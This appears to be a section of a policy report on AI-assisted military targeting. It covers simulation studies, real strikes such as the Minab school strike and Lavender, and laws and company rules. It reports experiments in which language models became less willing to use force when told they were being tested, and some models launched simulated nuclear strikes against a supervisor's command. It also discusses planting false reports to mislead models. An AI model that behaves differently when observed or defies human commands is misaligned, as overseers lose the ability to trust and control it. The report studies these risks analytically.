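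| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success had the most influence in 17 of the 20 models with the ordinary prompt, but civilian victims had the most influence in 12 with the test sentence. The main change was that the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian victims rose only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

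A good score in pre-deployment testing may therefore depend on the model being told about the test. If an army accepted only models with an average willingness below 10, the average model would pass with the test sentence and fail without it. Chupilkin recommends running the same cases with and without such cues, and checking both the average and which facts drive the answers.

The experiment does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The sentence was unusually direct, and a model could treat it as a request to apply human values. Subtler signs of a test might have a smaller effect. Chupilkin did not test whether the effect also occurs when the sentence appears in a document the model reads. If it does, an enemy could plant the sentence to make a military model more reluctant to act.

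### False reports in the intelligence

Most simulations give the model accurate information. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced part of the intelligence with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. It used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Nine models proposed a course of action for each scenario. Proposals earned up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting friendly troops. The total was divided by ten to give a score between 0 and 1.

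With accurate intelligence, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.84. Deleting 40% of the information lowered its score to 0.74, while replacing 40% with conflicting reports lowered it to 0.48. False information was therefore much more harmful than missing information. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction instead of asking for clarification or recommending caution.

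Part of the drop may have been unavoidable. If a false report replaces the only true one on some point, no reader can recover the truth from the file, and a sensible plan based on the file will still score badly. The researchers also made the replacements at random, whereas an adversary would choose the few facts that matter most and might keep the false reports consistent with each other, so the file would contain no contradictions.

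Another weakness in the grading is that the three language models that scored the proposals, using checklists by military lawyers, were among the nine models under test. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using these checklists agreed with human experts' legal judgements about 89% of the time. Errors of that size cannot explain a fall from 0.84 to 0.48, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

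When given accurate intelligence, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war in 92% of the situations where a rule applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and the small Llama 3.2 3B in 31%. A model's refusal rate did not reliably predict its compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and Claude 8.1%, although Claude complied more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

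### From simulated to real decisions

In a simulation, neither the model nor the person running it faces consequences for the model's decisions, and the model usually has to choose from a fixed list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of answers in other areas of nuclear policy. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were combinations or qualified versions of the listed options, so the lists had not completely distorted their choices. Most of the lists also did not let the model ask for another drone photograph, as a real adviser could.

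The models tested are a further limitation. Drinkall's were dated by late 2026, and even Chupilkin's did not include GPT-6 Astra. Armies may also train models on their own material and connect them to their own databases. The exact rates therefore poorly predict how any military system would behave. The sensitivity to wording is a more durable finding because it appears in several study designs and in models released over several years.

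Few studies compare models' decisions with people's. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which Lamparth and others found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But those experts played the game themselves and did not review the model's advice.

Almost none of the simulations include a person who can refuse a model's proposal, so they measure what the model proposes rather than what an army would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an exception. In experiments on 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, some models launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's command. A human veto is therefore reliable only if the model cannot fire the weapon without the person's approval.

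### Authorising an attack and classifying a target

A classifier estimates the probability that the barn is a weapons store. Whoever authorises a strike must also decide how bad each mistake would be. Under the rule described earlier, a probability of 0.80 is too low for a strike if hitting a civilian building is nine times as bad as missing a weapons store, but high enough if it is only three times as bad.

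A model that recommends a strike makes this comparison itself, usually without stating the harms it assumes. Chupilkin gave the models identical forecasts with both prompts, so the drop in willingness came from how they weighed the facts rather than from different beliefs about them. An attacker might therefore change a recommendation without supplying any false information. This is a reason to ask the model for a probability and let people set the threshold for acting, although the probability can also be wrong.

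Models can fail separately at classifying a site and at deciding whether to attack it. In Drinkall's simulations, the list correctly labelled a hospital, and models sometimes attacked it anyway. Better classification would not have prevented those strikes, but an officer who had to approve them could have seen the problem immediately. In *WARBENCH*, the models that recognised more of the applicable legal rules also broke fewer of them, which suggests that many violations happened because the model did not notice that a site was protected. An officer who relied on the same description might also miss this.

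## Records of AI-assisted targeting in real operations

Most simulations leave out a person who can refuse a machine's proposal, but militaries have employed such people for decades. The best-documented cases come from air defence and predate language models. Official inquiries into them published what the system recorded, what the crew believed and how long they had to decide. Evidence from the recent wars in Gaza and Iran comes mostly from anonymous officials and press statements.

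### Two air-defence crews

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. During a fight with Iranian gunboats, crew members told the captain that it was descending and that the code belonged to a fighter jet. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected a correct reading by Aegis. The inquiry's account fits that description less clearly, because the crew misread or misreported correct data rather than seeing the verdict "civilian" and overruling it. A clearer display might have helped them more than greater trust in the system.

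On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile of the type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They got no reply from the jet's identification transponder and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for radar-homing missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

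The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced part of the problem to the base rate. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, half of its missile alarms would be false.

Telling the crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a second source of information that they could check in the time they had.

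Air defence is a fairly narrow task. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy because AI can process information faster than any human team. It calls for immediate attention from policymakers because the technology is moving into ground operations and cities, where it may have to tell fighters from civilians without the transponders that help identify aircraft.

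### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to an enemy and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender is a database of people whom software has linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, reportedly because they resemble known members. Public descriptions of both systems concern pattern matching, so these systems provide better evidence about human review than about language models.

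Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli army until 2023, said that the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, studied that war and found that the system lacked examples of non-targets, because the army had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A classifier trained on few examples of harmless buildings is likely to mistake more of them for targets.

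In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony about Lavender from six intelligence officers and shared it with The Guardian. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed up to 37,000 men, and that the army approved its wide use after finding it 90% accurate on a sample. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those men were listed wrongly. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a "stamp of approval". +972 reported that the check often consisted of confirming that the target was male.

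The army replied that some of these claims were baseless and others reflected a misunderstanding of its rules. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be partly true, since the army mostly described what its rules require and the officers described what they did.

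Later reporting disputes the 20-second figure. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, says the first accounts were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. According to this account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. This is consistent with a remark by one of +972's own sources, who said that a low-ranking militant did not justify much time or staff, so people accepted that the software would sometimes be wrong.

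More time would help hurried analysts, but careful analysts would still approve the same strikes if their commanders had set a low standard. Under the cost rule described earlier, acting on every name from a 90% accurate list makes sense only if wrongly killing a civilian is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. That figure doesn't count harm to relatives and neighbours, but The Guardian's sources said attacks on low-ranking militants typically destroyed whole homes.

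The dispute remains open because the officers spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot inspect the army's review records. To settle it, those records would have to show how long each analyst looked at each file and how often analysts rejected a name.

### How Maven speeds up a strike

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over.

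At a Palantir conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained Maven's part in the 2026 war against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system first combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, then generates options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Maven therefore handles most of the steps between the drone photograph and the officer in the barn example.

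In a Palantir video described by KTVZ, Stanley said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Moving detections by hand was slow, but each transfer also gave someone a reason to look at the target again.

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 staff to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were probably not checking targets, so the figures do not show how much the review of targets has decreased.

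The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. According to TechYes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had raised US capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. Checking 5,000 targets a day for an hour each would require 625 people working eight-hour days.

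The number of strikes alone does not show that the checks were short, because an army can prepare files on fixed sites such as naval bases years before a war, and many people can review them at the same time. But a constant error rate does more harm as the pace rises. If one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, an army makes such a mistake about every ten days when it strikes 100 targets a day, and about five times a day when it strikes 5,000.

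### What Claude reportedly did

Maven began with computer-vision models that find objects in images. A speaker in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* contrasts these task-specific models with the language models now used in military decision support. The language models also draw on social media and intercepted communications, which an enemy can fake.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's language model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* relays reports that Claude worked inside Maven as a "reasoning mechanism" and helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

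This description is too vague to show how much depended on the model. A model that summarises a file, one that ranks sites and one that classifies a building as military could all count as a reasoning mechanism. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools help to sift large amounts of data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav, *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). His statement fits any of the three roles, since a person can approve a strike after a model has selected what to show them.

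### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab in southern Iran. CIGI reports at least 157 deaths, most of them students, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reports at least 175. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found that the United States was responsible. Later press reports give three main explanations for the strike, which have different implications for human review.

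The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated target data. An analysis of satellite images by The Washington Post and outside experts, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), showed that the school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. A wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had separate entrances by early 2016. A US official said that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error about the target's location. The target data may therefore have been about ten years out of date.

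A second explanation is that people missed or ignored warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. It also describes flaws in the target databases and a delayed move to a new one. In response to Bloomberg, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases, did not directly address these problems and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. If the note existed, the military already had the correct information but failed to get it to the person who approved the strike.

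The third explanation is reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a September 2026 Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Semafor's sources also blamed outdated data, but they blamed people rather than AI. The two accounts differ on whether AI made the mistake harder to catch.

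Semafor also explains that a human reviewer could have approved the strike in good faith, because anyone who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Analysts can compare new satellite images with old ones in detail, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Without one, the reviewer and the software would have relied on the same false record, which would have had the same effect as a planted falsehood even though nobody had planted it.

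*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) offers a way to combine the explanations. It argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but turned it into a decision at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible and fits the staffing cuts in Bloomberg's account. Investigators could confirm it only by showing that somebody would have ordered new images under the older, slower procedure.

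The US military has misidentified targets before without any language model, which is a reason for caution about blaming AI for the strike on the school in Minab. Crootof (2026) compares that strike with a 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 US strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. Correct data would probably have prevented the Minab strike with or without AI, but removing the AI and keeping the old data might not have.

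Some targeting experts want more automation, according to The Decoder. Software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would probably have worked in Minab, where the school was listed online and its playground was visible from above. The check is weaker against an enemy who expects it, because fighters storing rockets in a barn could try to have the barn listed as a school. A mismatch between the map and the target file should therefore lead to a closer look, and neither source should automatically override the other.

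### The companies' statements and the official inquiry

Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). This claim is narrow, because software can work as designed and still give an outdated record to a person who has too little time to question it.

Anthropic has said less about the case. When the war began, it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's military use. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Anthropic does not know, it cannot check whether Claude misread the file or was never used to assess it.

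As of 26 November, according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released the findings that could answer these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that investigators opened an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, while the military delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions about AI targeting and civilian protection for lawmakers to ask defence officials.

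### Human approval before Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House of Representatives group that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned that people might not have time to authenticate what they approve.

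The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic. The hearing is therefore good evidence of critics' fears, but no witness could describe from the inside how officers currently review Maven's output.

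Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, lists three kinds of decisions in which armies are using AI: choosing targets, choosing the kind of force, and judging how much the likely civilian casualties should count. An officer who approves a complete plan may be accepting AI output on all three. The officer could spot a misclassified building and still overlook a poor estimate of how many people live next door.

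In a public statement on military AI, the digital rights group Access Now rejected the idea that a human in the loop or limits built into a model can prevent the harm from AI-accelerated targeting, and argued that such measures help make the practice seem normal. The strike on the school in Minab supports part of this argument, since the formal requirement for human approval did not prevent it. But a person with a recent photograph and the authority to stop the strike might have done so. The case is stronger evidence against approval based on the machine's own file than against human review in general.

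New tools may increase the pressure on reviewers. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software built on AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task without waiting for instructions, and reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Commanders could in principle use the time saved in producing options to check them, but only if the army limited how many it acted on. If a tool produced a new option every ten seconds and each took six minutes to check, checking them all would keep 36 reviewers busy.

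### Camouflage and decoys

The tyres on Russian bombers suggest that armies try to deceive machine recognition. Ordinary camouflage can also work. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted in Air Force Times, estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Soldiers who hide a vehicle from drone pilots may therefore also defeat the software, even if they know nothing about it.

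The same article cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were right 84% of the time. At those rates, an analyst who studied the image could correct many of Maven's mistakes, but one who accepted its identifications without checking would do worse than an analyst working without it. These figures predate the war in Iran, and the system may have improved since.

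Decoys can also deceive people. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Russian ships had fired at least ten cruise missiles at Ukraine's wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, after drones spotted the decoys and passed on their positions. A human reviewer looking at the same drone footage would not have prevented the mistake. Someone with another kind of evidence, such as a heat image or a radio intercept, might have noticed that the launchers were fake.

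All of these deceptions target cameras, vision software or human observers. None of the accounts from Gaza, Iraq, Ukraine or Iran described here shows an enemy changing a language model's verdict on the use of force. The attacks on language models were laboratory experiments, and the failure in Minab apparently required no deception by Iran.

### How secrecy limits the evidence

The US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024 show how little outsiders can conclude from records of AI-assisted targeting. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that Project Maven's computer vision had helped to find the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes. But *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, published by Tech Policy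 Press, reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in Iraq from reported AI-enabled strikes, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without knowing that, a military also cannot determine whether someone had deceived the AI.

Successful deceptions would also be hard to recognise. If a false post persuades a model that the barn holds irrigation pipe, no strike takes place, so no civilian deaths prompt an inquiry. If a false report leads to an attack on a civilian building, the result looks like an ordinary intelligence error. Whoever planted the false information has good reason to keep quiet, because the same trick may work again.

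The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. If a successful deception had only a 5% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would lower the odds that one had occurred by just 5%. But nobody has shown that one did occur. To find out, investigators would need a record of the model's input and output, and of what the officer saw before approving the strike.

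## What laws, military directives and company rules require

Existing rules seldom require armies to keep such records and to give reviewers enough evidence to reject a wrong verdict, though a law could. The main US military rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a detailed article on human oversight of civilian systems. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States proposed in 2023, is a non-binding statement that other governments can endorse.

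| | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must do | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | Use appropriate care |
| What they must be given | Training, a clear interface and a way to switch the system off | Knowledge of the system's limits and of automation bias | Training, including on automation bias |
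| Manipulated input | AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing" | AI must withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes | Not mentioned |
| Military decision-support systems | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but not binding |

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop or manual control. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

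The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where a weapon operates. In practice, the Pentagon has to match human involvement to risk, considering the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. This approach suits both a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile attack and an officer with hours to study a barn. But the officer can't use it to judge whether 20 seconds of study would be enough. An enemy can also change the risk after the assessment, for example by planting false reports in an area where reports used to be reliable.

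The directive is more specific about equipment. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, report the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. These requirements are useful but mostly concern the machine, so an interface could meet all of them without showing the operator any independent evidence about the target.

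The directive is stricter about manipulation than its vague central phrase suggests. Testing must give confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testing against a fixed list of old attacks should not be enough. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. If an enemy began laying tyres on its bombers, for example, an autonomous weapon designed to recognise bombers might need another review. However, the directive sets no maximum attack success rate.

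Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The best-documented failures of human review, including the Patriot crews' attacks on friendly jets, occurred in this kind of air defence.

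The directive's largest gap is that it covers only weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that this leaves out decision-support systems, even those that generate lists of targets. A missile that chose the barn on its own would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A language model that classified the barn as a weapons store would need neither approval under the directive, even if an officer relied completely on its classification. The laws of war would still apply to the strike.

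### The overdue revision and the bills in Congress

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to finish it, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. No revised text was public by early December.

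The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. It also holds commanders accountable at every level and orders standard methods for testing AI. But the phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors neglect such oversight. A classified annex may contain more.

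Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. That would include the model in the barn example.

The Senate committee's draft was more detailed about what people must receive. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), systems would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators would need records like these to examine a suspected deception.

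The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive adversaries. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers to do so. The draft would also prohibit lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026), which would put that undefined phrase into law.

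The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the bill on 8 December. Negotiated bills often differ from both committees' drafts, so the provisions described here are proposals, not current law.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Despite the headline, the command did not yet exist in December.

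As of 30 November, the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

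The command's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and the quoted parts do not mention how people will check targets. The plan includes new robotics career fields, which matters for oversight because Directive 3000.09 relies on "trained operators". Training for these fields could include practice with deceptive input, but the announced plans do not mention any.

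### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that prioritise emergency patients or help police judge the reliability of evidence. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

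Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This addresses the risk that a person with full power to overrule a machine may not use it. Awareness is a weak remedy, though. In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled doctors despite their AI training.

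Only one provision in the article requires a particular arrangement of reviewers. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control. Two people who compare the same altered photograph may both accept it, but the rule would catch some careless approvals.

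Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits this description, although the Act does not name it. A forged test result in a patient's record arguably fits too, but a developer can do little to stop it if the model has no other source to compare it with.

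Neither of the two articles requires overseers to see evidence that the attacker could not have altered. Article 14 calls for them to watch for anomalies, but a good forgery looks normal. A hospital could give a doctor the training and authority that the Act demands, and the doctor could still approve a wrong verdict because the record was false.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use a language model to choose targets without complying with the human oversight requirements in Article 14, while a hospital using the same model for triage would have to comply.

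The hospital has more time to comply because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

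The Political Declaration covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the other two texts leave out. Governments that endorse it agree that people who use or approve such systems should be trained well enough to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This makes the declaration one of the few texts besides Article 14 that name the bias. It has no enforcement mechanism, and it calls for rigorous testing but doesn't mention an enemy who tampers with the input.

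A binding treaty on autonomous weapons looks distant. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, described the convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva as a discussion of what could become the basis of a future agreement.

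The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that most others support.

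The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a significant achievement, since the talks could have ended with no agreement. But the negotiations concern weapons that kill without human control, so even a strong treaty might not cover a model that recommends a target to a person, which is how militaries have reportedly used language models so far.

### Anthropic's two limits

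Company contracts can restrict uses that the law allows. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its rules but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might become critical for defence but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

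On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation on 8 April.

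The later rulings also differ. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the California court had found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, which was based on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court based its decision on whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

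The dispute had less to do with the officer in the barn example than the publicity suggests. Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that act without a person, so it still allowed Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets for human approval. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit and Directive 3000.09 both mainly distinguish weapons that act without a person from systems that need human approval, and neither covers a reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends.

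The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it also makes agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The approval rule has a sound purpose, because someone who broke into a supplier could otherwise alter a model's classifications unnoticed. But if enemies discovered a text that makes the model classify weapons stores as civilian, the supplier would need permission to fix the model, and a slow approval would give the enemy more time to use the text.

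### Other companies' rules

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard with conditions. The part of its Pentagon agreement that it published in February 2026 bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The condition therefore depends on what those rules require, and Directive 3000.09 requires judgement, not control. OpenAI told critics that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not weaken it. This adds little protection where the rules were already permissive. In February 2025, Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

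Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, sets rules for a model's behaviour and ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

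Such a rule could help with classification. Suppose an army's policy requires two independent sources before a model may return "weapons store", and the file on the barn contains only one. A model that followed the rule would return "undetermined", even if the officer pressed for an answer. The rule would not help if an attacker had planted two sources that looked independent, because the model would then return the wrong classification while following the rule.

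### A reviewer in name only

Critics argue that requiring a human reviewer does not ensure a genuine review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people may gradually hand their reasoning over to a decision-support system while formally remaining in control. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work. If software replaces most of them and one officer approves the result, the process still satisfies a rule requiring human approval but loses most of those checks. Such a rule can even do harm if it reassures the public and leaves the officer to take the blame.

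One reply is that final approval was meant to be one of several safeguards. In the US view, people also exercise judgement when they test a weapon, write the rules of engagement and decide where to use it. This is a good argument for a system that shoots down missiles over open sea, where planners can foresee most situations. It is weaker for a village, where each building must be assessed separately and the enemy can change which ones are military targets after planning ends.

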